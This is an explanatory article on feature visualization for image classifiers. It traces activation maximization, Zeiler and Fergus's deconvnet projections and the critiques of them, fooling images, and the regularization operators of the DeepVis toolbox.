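# Feature visualization by optimization and the viewers built on it, from DeepVis to OpenAI Microscope

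## How a vision network responds to images, and two ways to ask what a unit detects

Feature visualization is a method for studying neural networks that process images. A researcher picks one part of a trained network and has a computer build an image, usually starting from random noise, that makes this part respond very strongly. The image is a clue to what the part detects, such as an edge at some angle or dog fur. The method dates from 2009. Researchers at universities, Google and OpenAI later built public tools around it, including the DeepVis toolbox, DeepDream, the Lucid library and the website OpenAI Microscope. People still disagree about how far to trust the images as explanations.

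### From pixels to class scores

Most of this work concerns convolutional image classifiers, which take in an image and output one score for each class on a fixed list, such as "volcano" or "bell pepper". Researchers have used these methods most to study InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced this network, which takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs 1,000 class scores. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 150,528 numbers.

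The network has 22 layers of adjustable numbers, called weights, in between. A convolutional layer groups its weights into filters, small blocks that slide across the image. Course slides by Desai and Li (2025) give the example of a 5 × 5 × 3 filter on a 32 by 32 pixel colour image. At each position, the computer multiplies the filter's 75 weights by the 75 numbers in the patch underneath, adds up the products, and adds one constant (the bias). The result is a single number, which is large when the patch resembles the filter. Sliding the filter over every position gives a 28 by 28 grid of these numbers, called a channel. InceptionV1's first layer has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, which move two pixels at a time, so it produces 64 channels of 112 by 112.

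ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with zero, and max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small window. The first pooling step in InceptionV1 uses 3 by 3 windows and shrinks each channel to 56 by 56, which loses some detail about exact position. Filters in the next layer work on these channels instead of on pixels, so they can combine, for example, two edges into a corner. By the end there are 1,024 channels, each only 7 by 7. The network averages each channel down to one number and computes the class scores as weighted sums of these averages. Finally, softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

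A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the scores match the labels on a large set of example images. For the networks discussed here, that set is usually the version of ImageNet used in a yearly contest that began in 2010, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). It has 1,000 classes, more than a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024). It is a peculiar sample of the world. Dog breeds account for more than 10% of it, and Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from several classes. Some of that overlap is unavoidable because some classes are parts of others, as with "car wheel" and "sports car".

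A unit is whichever element of the network a researcher chooses to measure, either a single neuron (one position in one channel) or a whole channel. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given image; for a channel, people usually take the sum or average over the grid. A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the input that can affect it. In InceptionV1 that patch is 7 pixels wide in the first layer, 11 after the first pooling step and 19 after the next 3 by 3 filter, and it keeps growing from there. (Szegedy and colleagues use the same term for the whole 224 by 224 input.)

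The notes for Stanford's course CS231n, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, describe a whole network as a single differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. For any unit and any image, a computer can therefore calculate how much the unit's activation would change if one input number rose slightly. One backward pass gives this result for all 150,528 input numbers, and the list of results is the gradient of the activation with respect to the image.

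### The preferred stimulus

Describing a unit by the input that excites it most is a practice from neuroscience, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel. In 1958 the two began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats while projecting small spots onto the retina. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, recalled a cell that had not responded for three or four hours, then "went off like a machine gun" as they pushed a glass slide into the projector. The cell was responding to the faint, straight shadow of the glass's edge, in a narrow range of orientations, and not to the black dot on the slide.

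The paper that followed, *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (Hubel and Wiesel, 1959), is based on thorough studies of 45 cells in 24 cats, with two to nine hours of observation per cell. Hubel and Wiesel mapped each receptive field into excitatory regions, where light raised the firing rate, and inhibitory regions, where light lowered it. One cell responded weakly to a one-degree spot in the centre of its field and did not respond to an eight-degree spot covering the whole field. A vertical slit of light, one degree by eight, activated it strongly, but a horizontal slit of the same size had no effect. Adding the excitatory and inhibitory effects explains these responses. The vertical slit filled an upright excitatory strip and missed the inhibitory areas on either side, while the horizontal slit fell mostly on those areas. The vertical slit is this cell's preferred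 stimulus, at least among the patterns that Hubel and Wiesel tried.

The two had prepared spots and found the line by accident. Anyone who looks for a preferred stimulus by trying a set of pictures runs the same risk, because the set may not include the right one.

### Searching a dataset or synthesizing an image

The direct counterpart of Hubel and Wiesel's method for an artificial network is to run a large collection of photographs through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and keep the photographs that activate it most strongly. These are the unit's dataset examples, and Nguyen and colleagues note that people commonly look at the top nine.

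The alternative is to make the image. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed this for deep networks and named it activation maximization. With the weights fixed, the aim is to find

x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where x is the image as a list of numbers, a(x) is the unit's activation, ‖x‖ is the length of the list (the square root of the sum of its squares) and ρ is a fixed limit. The computer starts from random pixels, calculates the gradient, and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

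x_new = x + ε · ∂a/∂x

with ε as the step size. Erhan and colleagues then rescaled the image to the average length of the real examples and repeated the process until the activation stopped rising by much. This is gradient ascent. It uses the same machinery as training, except that here the weights stay frozen and the image changes.

The main weakness of dataset examples is that photographs contain both what activates a unit and whatever tends to accompany it. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, the picture alone doesn't show which of the two matters. Nguyen and colleagues found a captioning network that confused the two. They used an image generator to synthesize realistic images that would make the network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without any birds. When they erased the bird from a real photograph, the network still captioned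 it as containing one. Ordinary photographs of birds on branches could hardly have exposed this fault, since they show both. Dataset examples are also limited to what is in the collection, and even nine good ones can all show the same kind of thing when the unit responds to several.

Dataset examples have advantages, though. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) points out that a dataset offers variety and includes images that activate a unit moderately or hardly at all, whereas optimization generally gives one extreme. A photograph is also an input the network could plausibly receive in use.

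Synthesized images carry no such assurance, because most possible arrangements of pixels look like nothing recognizable, and some of them activate units very strongly. Nguyen and colleagues optimized an image for a classifier's "bell pepper" output. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees only coloured noise. Olah and colleagues compare such results to optical illusions. To prevent this, nearly all later versions of the method add a regularizer, a penalty or operation that steers the image away from noise. Researchers began only around 2020 to test whether people learn more from the improved images than from photographs.

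### The linear case, and where it breaks down

A unit with two inputs can show what activation maximization computes. Suppose its weights are 3 and 4, so that a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, and x has length at most 1. Without a limit on length, the activation would have no maximum, because doubling x doubles the activation. The input (1, 0) gives 3 and (0, 1) gives 4. In general, the activation equals the length of the weight vector, √(9 + 16) = 5, times the length of x, times the cosine of the angle between them. It is largest when x has length 1 and points in the same direction as the weights. That input is (0.6, 0.8), and its activation is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.

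Gradient ascent reaches the same point. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. Starting from (1, 0), with a step size of 0.1 and a rescaling to length 1 after each step, the activation rises from 3 to about 4.04, then to about 4.56, and continues towards 5. The preferred stimulus is the filter itself, scaled to fit the limit, and Erhan and colleagues state the same result for the first layer of any such network. Optimization is unnecessary for that layer because the weights can be displayed as a small picture. Hubel's "simple" cells are similar in that a map of a cell's excitatory and inhibitory regions is enough to predict the line that the cell responds to most strongly.

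If we add a third pixel with weight 0, and it happens to equal the second pixel in every photograph in the dataset, the strongest image the dataset could contain is about (0.73, 0.49, 0.49), with an activation of about 4.12. The third pixel has no effect on the unit, but it is fairly bright in this image because it accompanies the second pixel, as the branch accompanies the bird. Gradient ascent doesn't raise the third pixel, because its weight is 0, and the rescaling shrinks it towards zero, so the synthesized image is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

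A single filter may not describe a unit that comes after a ReLU. For example, suppose the input is a single pixel x, with brightness running from −1 (black) through 0 (mid-grey) to 1 (white). One first-layer neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and a second-layer unit adds the two, so its activation is |x|. The activation is highest, at 1, for both white and black, and the starting point determines which one gradient ascent finds. Erhan and colleagues suggested that when different starts lead to different images, one could average them, keep the strongest or display them all. Averaging would be a mistake here because it gives mid-grey, where the activation is 0.

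Max pooling is insensitive to position within its window, as this unit is to brightness, because it outputs the largest value wherever that value occurs. Hubel described similar behavior in the cells he and Wiesel called "complex", which respond about equally to a line of the right orientation anywhere in the receptive field. A ReLU can also stall the gradient ascent. When its input is negative, its output is zero and stays zero under small changes, so no gradient passes through it. Erhan and colleagues measured a unit's activation before its own non-linearity, which removes the problem for that unit but not for the layers below.

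A deep network stacks many thousands of these switches. The activation can then have many separate peaks, and gradient ascent climbs one of them with no guarantee that it is the highest. What remains of the linear picture is local. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear class score, in which the size of each weight measures how much its pixel matters, and observe that this reasoning does not carry over directly to a deep network. Close to one particular image I₀, however, a linear function approximates the class score S:

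S(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w is the gradient of S at I₀

So the gradient plays the part of the filter, but only for that image and its near neighbours.

### Feature visualization and attribution

This local gradient has two uses. In feature visualization, a computer follows it for hundreds or thousands of steps, recalculating it each time, to produce a new image that shows something the unit responds to in general. In attribution, a researcher uses it to work out which parts of one existing image mattered for the network's response.

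Simonyan and colleagues did both with the same network. For each class, they started with a blank image and changed it to raise the class score, producing a picture that isn't based on any particular photograph. They also made saliency maps, which mark each pixel of a given photograph by the size of the class score's gradient there (for a colour image, the largest of the three values). A saliency map takes a single backward pass and contains information about where objects are. Although their network had trained only on class labels, they used its maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localization contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner.

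Suppose a network classifies a photograph as "sports car" and the saliency map is brightest at the wheels. The map is evidence about this photograph, but it doesn't show whether a wheel lying in a scrapyard would also raise the class score. A feature visualization of the "sports car" output might help with that question, but it wouldn't explain why this photograph received its score. The two methods are easy to confuse in older papers because the vocabulary had not settled. Olah and colleagues mention that some authors used "feature visualization" as a name for attribution. The deconvnet runs a network backwards from one activation to show the pattern in a given image that caused it. Simonyan and colleagues compare it to their saliency maps because its result is also specific to one image.

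## Deconvnet projections, 2013

The first layer of a vision network is easy to inspect because its filters can be viewed as small images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted a comparable view of the higher layers. Activation maximization already existed, but they objected that it needs careful initialization and gives no information about how much an input can vary before the unit stops responding. They instead took the photographs in the dataset that most activated each channel, then used a deconvnet to run the network backwards from the activations and show which part of each photograph was responsible. Zeiler and other colleagues had proposed the deconvnet in 2011 as a way of learning features without labels. The 2013 version does no learning and takes all its weights from a trained classifier.

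### Running the network backwards

The classifier has eight layers and closely follows AlexNet, the network with which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The researcher runs one photograph through the network and stores the activations, then keeps a single activation in one layer and sets the others in that layer to zero. The fifth layer outputs 256 channels of 6 by 6 after pooling, so only one of its 9,216 values can be nonzero after this step. Unpooling, rectifying and filtering then carry that value down to the layer below.

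Max pooling discards most of its input, so no exact reversal exists. To get an approximate one, the computer records a switch for each pooling window during the forward pass, which is the position of the largest number. Take a 2 by 2 window with 1 and 5 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row:

(1, 5; 2, 0) → 5 → (0, 5; 0, 0)

Pooling outputs 5 and records its position, "top right", as the switch. Unpooling puts the 5 back in the top right and fills the other three positions with zeros, so the 1 and the 2 are lost. In lower layers, the value that reaches a window is usually a reconstruction, not the original maximum, but the switch still determines where it goes.

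Rectifying applies a ReLU to the reconstructed values. Zeiler and Fergus did this to keep them non-negative, like the activations in the forward pass.

Filtering reverses the convolution by using the transposed filter to spread each number over a patch, in proportion to the weights used in the forward pass. If a filter had only two weights, 2 and −1, a value of 5 would become 10 and −5 in the layer below. Contributions from overlapping patches add up, and the next rectifying step removes the −5 unless other contributions outweigh it. In practice, programmers get the same result by flipping each filter vertically and horizontally and convolving as usual. The computer repeats the three operations layer by layer until it reaches the pixels.

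Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that this is almost the same calculation as the gradient. Backpropagation also uses the transposed filters and sends each value to the position that held the maximum in pooling. The two differ only at the ReLU, and much of the later criticism is based on that difference. The gradient passes through a neuron if the neuron's input was positive on the way up, whereas the deconvnet passes any value that is positive on the way down, regardless of the neuron's input on the way up. Suppose three neurons had inputs of 3, −2 and 1 on the way up, and the values −1, 4 and 2 reach them on the way down. The gradient rule turns these values into −1, 0 and 2, and the deconvnet rule turns them into 0, 4 and 2. A later variant, guided backpropagation, applies both conditions and gives 0, 0 and 2.

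A deconvnet image is specific to one input photograph, so the same unit gives a different image for each photograph. The switches come from the photograph and make the result resemble a small piece of it, with some structures strengthened and others missing. Zeiler and Fergus stress that their projections are "not samples from the model", since the procedure is not generative. Qin, Yu and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey of visualization methods, *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (2018), where a deconvnet finds a pattern in an existing image and activation maximization synthesizes one. A deconvnet is therefore limited to what is in the image collection, just as dataset examples are. The DeepVis toolbox later showed deconvnet images in separate panels next to its optimized ones.

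### What the projections showed

Zeiler and Fergus took a random selection of channels in layers 2 to 5, found each channel's nine strongest activations in the ImageNet validation set, and projected them. They printed each projection beside the matching patch of photograph. They showed nine per channel because the differences among them give an idea of how much the input can vary and still activate the channel strongly.

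Channels in layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Those in layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. Layer 4 channels were more specific to classes, and one responded to dog faces and another to birds' legs. In layer 5, the projections showed whole objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs. The nine projections for a channel generally looked more alike than the nine patches did, because the projections left out much of what surrounded the pattern.

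One channel in layer 5 shows why this could be useful. Its nine patches seem to have little in common, and anyone looking only at the photographs would probably study the objects in the foreground. The projections contain the grass behind them, which makes grass a candidate for what the channel responds to. As in the bird-and-branch problem, the photographs alone left this unclear. Zeiler and Fergus did not test the grass explanation separately, for instance by pasting grass into other photographs.

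They also tracked how channels changed during training by projecting each channel's strongest activation at eight points between the first and the 64th pass through the data. The lower layers settled within a few passes, but the upper layers took 40 to 50 to develop. The researchers saw this as a reason to train networks to full convergence.

### Repairing the 2012 network

The visualizations revealed two problems in AlexNet. Its first-layer filters covered very high and very low frequencies (fine and coarse detail) with little in between, and its second-layer projections showed aliasing, a false pattern that appears when samples are too far apart. The first-layer filters move four pixels at a time, so stripes that repeat every 5 pixels look like stripes that repeat every 20. Sampling every second pixel avoids this error in this case.

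Zeiler and Fergus shrank the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and reduced the stride (the distance a filter moves at each step) from 4 to 2. The new first layer had more distinctive filters and fewer "dead" ones, and the aliasing in the second layer disappeared. On the validation set, top-5 error (the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five highest-scoring classes) fell from 18.1% for their replication of AlexNet to 16.5% for the new network. Top-1 error, which counts only the highest-scoring class, fell from 40.5% to 38.4%.

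It is unclear how much of this gain came from the visualizations. Krizhevsky and colleagues had split their network across two graphics cards and so left out many connections in layers 3 to 5. The new network restored those connections, so the changes to the filters and stride may not account for the whole improvement. Zeiler and Fergus also reduced the error further, to 16.0%, by adding channels to layers 3 to 5, a change for which they give no visual reason. The frequency problem was visible in the first-layer filters without a deconvnet; the deconvnet's own contribution was to show the aliasing in layer 2. Still, this is an early example of researchers looking inside an image classifier, finding a specific fault and ending up with a measurably better network, and few visualization methods have such an example.

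### The occlusion test

To validate the projections, Zeiler and Fergus ran a separate experiment. They slid a grey square over a photograph and, at each position, recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activation of the layer 5 channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. They also projected that channel with the deconvnet to see whether its activation fell when the square covered the region shown in the projection.

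In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest channel's projection showed the dog's face. Covering the face reduced the channel's activation and sharply lowered the probability of "Pomeranian". When the face was covered but the ball was visible, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to text on the bodywork, but the class score depended most on the wheel. In a third photograph, which contained several objects, the strongest channel responded to human faces, while the classifier was sensitive to the dog. The last two cases show that the most active channel need not be the one that determines the classification.

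Activation fell when the square covered the projected region, which confirms that the projection is in the right place for the three photographs Zeiler and Fergus print. They concluded that the projections also show the image structure that stimulates the channel. But a plain copy of the same region would have passed the test equally well, so the test cannot establish that the details inside the region are the ones the channel detects.

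In another occlusion experiment, which did not use the deconvnet, they hid parts of five frontal photographs of dogs. Hiding the same part of the face changed the layer 5 activations in a fairly consistent way from dog to dog. On their measure of disagreement, where lower means more consistent, the left eye scored 0.069 and random locations 0.107. This is modest evidence, from very few images, that the network represents which parts correspond across faces.

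### The objection that the backward pass copies the input

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient Deconvolutional Networks*, asked what a deconvnet image would look like if one chose a different neuron and kept everything else the same. The backward pass depends on the chosen neuron and on information saved during the forward pass, which for a deconvnet is the pooling switches. If the image describes the neuron, choosing another neuron should change the image.

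Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, kept the switches fixed, and started the backward pass from three places: the most active neuron, a random neuron, and a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The three images barely differed. They were most alike when the pass started at the class outputs, but they were also similar at the last pooling layer, which corresponds to Zeiler and Fergus's layer 5. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that such images are poor direct descriptions of neurons, particularly in deep layers. If they are right, a projection may seem to match a unit largely because someone searched the dataset for a photograph that excites that unit.

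The result is less surprising when compared with the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves. If one keeps each wave's position (phase) but replaces its strength with random numbers, the image's outlines remain recognizable. Pooling switches also record where things are but not how strong they are. Rectifying during the backward pass preserves the sign of the signal, and Mahendran and Vedaldi found this step necessary for recovering clear edges.

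In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained why copying happens. They analysed a small network with random filters, which has learned nothing. Any filter that responds positively to a patch must point at least slightly in the direction of that patch. When many such filters are added together, the random parts that point in other directions cancel, so the sum is close to the patch itself. They proved that the result of guided backpropagation approaches the input image as the number of filters grows, whichever class output it starts from. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, on the order of a thousand filters are enough for a close match.

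The deconvnet also needs max pooling to reproduce an image in a random network. It ignores which neurons were active in the forward pass, so without pooling it adds up filters indiscriminately and produces noise. Max pooling restores this information because the neuron it selects in each window nearly always has a positive response. Nie and colleagues confirmed both predictions by experiment. In a randomly weighted VGG-16, a much deeper classifier from 2014, the deconvnet reproduced a photograph of a tabby cat in fine detail.

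Their tests on the trained VGG-16 are more troubling, since people use these methods on trained networks. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they compared the images produced from two randomly chosen class outputs. Deconvnet images changed far less with the class than gradient saliency maps did. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The saliency map changed a great deal, but the deconvnet image stayed almost the same.

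Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a general test. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the top layer, and checked whether the explanation changed. Gradient maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps hardly did, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a bug in that experiment that had exaggerated the effect in the early layers, but their corrected version still showed no change when they randomized the last layer. They also extended the finding to the deconvnet.

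Later work has qualified the test without overturning it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes custom tasks on which guided and ordinary backpropagation do equally well on a modified version of the test, so the choice of task evidently matters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still treats weight randomization as one of the strongest empirical arguments against guided backpropagation. As *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes, researchers now use attribution methods to correct and steer models as well as to illustrate them, so a misleading map can damage whatever they build on it.

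### What survives

Once a network is trained, the copying is only partial, because trained filters cover a small part of the space of possible patches and a patch that activates none of them is missing from the resulting image. Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 one stage at a time and found that guided backpropagation removed more of the photograph with each convolutional stage. Loading trained weights into the final, fully connected layers made almost no difference. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, likewise found that maps from a trained VGG-16 kept the edges of a bird and lost the leaves and branches around it. Colour disappeared in the lower layers and background in the higher ones. They studied guided backpropagation and three related methods, not the deconvnet, but deconvnet images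 can probably be interpreted the same way, as showing what information from the photograph the network passes on and as much weaker evidence of what any one unit responds to.

The grass channel fits this reading badly because a near-copy of each patch would have included the foreground objects, but the projections concentrated on the grass. The choice of unit may matter more at layer 5 than the house photograph suggests, or Zeiler and Fergus's network may behave differently from the standard AlexNet. Mahendran and Vedaldi noticed that the 2013 images were sharper than their own but could not obtain the modified network to find out why.

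Other parts of the 2013 work do not depend on what the pictures mean. The lower error rate is a measurement. Occlusion involves changing the input and observing the output, so an altered backward pass cannot distort the result. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that activation maximization also avoids this particular objection. It starts from noise, so no carefully chosen photograph supplies the switches, and the computer recalculates them whenever the image changes.

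## Gradient ascent on pixels and the DeepVis toolbox, 2009 to 2015

In activation maximization, gradient ascent that starts from noise often produces a different kind of noise instead of a recognizable image. This hardly mattered in the first experiments, which used very small images, but it became a serious problem once researchers applied the method to classifiers of full-sized photographs. The DeepVis toolbox of 2015 came out of attempts to correct it.

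### From digits to class scores

Erhan and colleagues studied two types of three-layer network that learn to model their inputs without labels. The inputs were 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits or 12 by 12 pixel patches of natural images. For each unit they ran gradient ascent from nine random starts, and most runs ended at roughly the same pattern with a similar activation. This surprised them, since a third-layer unit's activation could easily have had many separate peaks. Some patterns from the digit networks looked like rough digits, and some units in the natural-image networks responded most strongly to corners.

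They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units in its layer and found that most patterns were specific to their own unit. This check is useful because a pattern that activates every unit doesn't help tell them apart.

Different starting points no longer gave matching results when the patches grew to 20 by 20 pixels. A patch of that size has only 400 input numbers, a tiny fraction of InceptionV1's input. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked only because the data were simple. They doubted that a higher-layer unit would have a simple description for larger images, but hoped convolutional networks would help.

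In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) trained a much larger network, with nine layers and a billion connections, on 10 million unlabeled 200-by-200-pixel frames from YouTube videos. They then searched it for a neuron that could distinguish faces from other things, using a test set of 37,000 images, 13,026 of them faces. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. When they looked for the input vector of length 1 that maximized this neuron's output, the result looked like a face.

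The picture confirmed what Le and colleagues already knew, since they had picked the neuron for its response to labelled faces. Their control experiment is better evidence that the network had learned about faces from its data. After they removed every training image in which separate software found a face and trained the network again, the best neuron reached only 72.5% accuracy, below the 74% reached by the best of 100,000 simple linear filters. They also printed the 48 test images that most excited the neuron, reasoning that each method helps to check the other, because the strongest test images can reflect noise and gradient ascent can stop at a local peak.

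Simonyan and colleagues believed they were the first to apply activation maximization to an ImageNet classifier. Such a network has one output unit per class, so nobody has to search for the "face" neuron. They replaced Erhan's fixed length with a penalty (an L2 penalty, since it uses the sum of squares) and looked for the image I that maximizes

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S is the class score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The linear unit with weights 3 and 4 shows how little this changes. The maximum is at (3/2λ, 4/2λ), which for λ = 2.5 is (0.6, 0.8), the same answer as before. A different λ makes the image fainter or stronger but leaves the pattern alone.

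Simonyan and colleagues maximized the class's score before softmax, because optimization can raise a softmax probability simply by lowering the other classes' scores. If there are two classes and both score 2, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering the second score to −3 raises the first probability to 99.3%, although the image contains no more of the first class than before. They also tried maximizing the probability, but the resulting pictures were less distinct.

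In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues prefer maximizing the softmax output or its logarithm to maximizing the raw score. An image with a high raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to activate the "impala" unit too, and may even activate it more, because the two antelopes look alike. The image therefore doesn't show what is special about the hartebeest unit. The choice depends on whether one wants to know what activates a unit or what distinguishes it from other units.

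### Why plain ascent goes wrong

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) introduced the DeepVis toolbox and listed the typical faults of unregularized images. Some pixels have extreme values, high-frequency patterns cover the image, and copies of the same motif appear all over it without forming a whole.

Pixels can reach extreme values because, over short distances, a network behaves almost like the linear unit, whose activation has no maximum without a limit on length. The gradient contains no information about which pixel values occur in photographs, so nothing stops a pixel from going far beyond them. Because the network is nearly linear, many faint changes can also add up to a large effect. The network in the toolbox takes images of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, or 154,587 numbers. If the gradient for each number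 has an average size of 0.01, shifting every number by 0.01 in the favourable direction raises the activation by about 15, and a person might not notice any difference.

Yosinski and colleagues offer a separate hypothesis for the high-frequency patterns. Natural images contain much more energy in coarse structure than in fine structure. In the first layer of four separately trained networks, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five finest. A second-layer unit that uses both kinds of information would therefore need weights about 17 times as large on the fine filters, or their signal would be lost. Because the gradient passes back through the same weights, it would favour fine changes over coarse ones by a similar factor, and an image that follows it would fill up with fine detail.

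This is plausible, but the step about the weights is an inference from average activations, which came from a manuscript still in preparation. The researchers said more study was needed.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest in the survey that the search itself may cause the scattered motifs. Each step changes pixels individually, and it is easier to raise the "bell pepper" score by adding another patch of shiny green skin than by arranging the existing patches into one pepper. Alternatively, the network may never have learned the shape of a whole pepper.

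### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), supported the second possibility. They had hoped to produce recognizable pictures of each class, but instead got images that mean nothing to a person, which a version of AlexNet classified with near certainty.

Most of the experiments used an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the algorithm kept the image that the network had assigned to that class with the most confidence. It repeatedly picked one of these images, altered it at random, and stored the result for any class where it beat the current best. In the version where each pixel could change independently, the median confidence after 20,000 generations was only 21.59%, but for 45 classes the network gave at least 99% confidence to an image that looked like television static.

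In the other version, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. The median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, close to the classifier's median of 86.7% on real photographs that it classified correctly. Gradient ascent on the softmax probability produced a third kind of fooling image, mostly unrecognizable, with a confidence of 99.99%.

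Nguyen and colleagues think this happens because a classifier learns only to separate classes, not which images are likely to exist. It divides the space of possible images into regions, and photographs of starfish occupy only a small part of the "starfish" region. An image deep inside that region can get a very high score even if it is far from any photograph.

The images did share some features with their classes. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. In many images with a repeated element, removing some of the copies lowered the confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a network that had learned what whole objects look like should instead give lower confidence to an image with many pairs of fox ears. They conclude that networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than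 the overall structure of objects.

They also tested whether the images worked on other networks. When two networks differed only in their random starting weights, the second gave the same label as the first to about 64% of the images evolved on the first. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the figure was about 20%. So only some of what evolution found is common to networks trained on the same photographs. Retraining with 9,000 fooling images as an extra class cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but 15 rounds of such retraining did not help a network that classifies handwritten digits.

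For interpreting units, the main consequence is that an image can activate a unit very strongly without being a good description of what the unit does with photographs. Removing the fine noise isn't enough, since the patterned images were smooth and regular and fooled the network more often than the static did. The search needs a constraint that keeps it near natural images, but the constraint also influences the picture, so a researcher who sees a clear starfish has to work out how much of it came from the network.

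In a supplement, Nguyen and colleagues showed a trade-off between how recognizable the images were and how confidently the network classified them. Shrinking the pixel values slightly at every step made the images more recognizable but lowered average confidence to 98.6%. With stronger regularization, which included blurring, the images for many classes never reached 99% confidence, but some images became clearer.

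### Four ways to clean up an image

Yosinski and colleagues, a group that included all three of the fooling-image researchers, developed this approach the following year. A penalty like Simonyan's has to be a function that the computer can subtract from the activation. They used an operator r instead, which takes an image and returns a slightly more regular version of it. Each step is

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

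where η is the step size. The computer moves the image uphill and then cleans up the result. This is more general than a penalty because r can be any operation, including one that sets pixels to zero. Zero here means the average of the training images, which the computer subtracts from every input, so a zero pixel is neutral and not black.

L2 decay prevents a few extreme pixel values from dominating the image for long. It multiplies the whole image by 1 − θ, where θ is a small number, so larger values shrink by more. With θ = 0.1, a value of 100 loses 10 and a value of 1 loses 0.1.

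Gaussian blur removes high-frequency patterns by replacing each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. If a row of pixels alternates between 1 and −1, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours, with weights of ½ for itself and ¼ for each neighbour, turns every pixel to 0. The same average leaves a broad band of 1s unchanged except at its edges. Blurring takes more computation than the other operators, so Yosinski and colleagues did it only every few steps. Little is lost by blurring less often and slightly more each time, because several narrow blurs add up to one wide blur.

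After decay and blurring, the image still has faint patterns everywhere, because nearly every pixel has some small effect on the activation and gradient ascent changes them all, including those far from the main object. To clear the background, the third operator computes the length of each pixel's vector of red, green and blue values, then sets the pixels whose lengths fall below a chosen percentile, such as the 20th, to zero.

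A pixel can be vivid and still be irrelevant to the unit, in which case the third operator leaves it alone. The fourth operator removes the pixels that contribute least to the activation. The exact contribution of a pixel is the change in activation when that pixel becomes zero, but measuring it would take a separate forward pass for each of the 51,529 pixels. Yosinski and colleagues used the local linear approximation instead:

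contribution ≈ |x_R · g_R + x_G · g_G + x_B · g_B|

where x_R, x_G and x_B are the pixel's three colour values and g_R, g_G and g_B are the gradients for them, all from one backward pass. Because of the absolute value, a pixel that strongly lowers the activation also counts as important and survives the clipping, and gradient ascent then corrects it in the usual way.

Each operator helps somewhat on its own and does damage when it is too strong. Too much decay stops the optimization from working at all, and too much clipping makes the images harder to read. Since the settings also interact, the researchers tried 300 random combinations, looked at the resulting images, and kept four combinations that complemented each other:

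| Combination | Decay per step | Blur width (every 4 steps) | Pixels clipped for small length | Pixels clipped for small contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.3 | no blur | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 90% |

For the "gorilla" output, the first combination showed a few important regions on an empty background, the second showed fine detail, and the third showed broader shapes. The fine detail in the second probably comes from the heavy decay. When an image loses 30% of its strength at every step, only about 3% of any change is left after ten steps, so the image consists mostly of the last few gradients.

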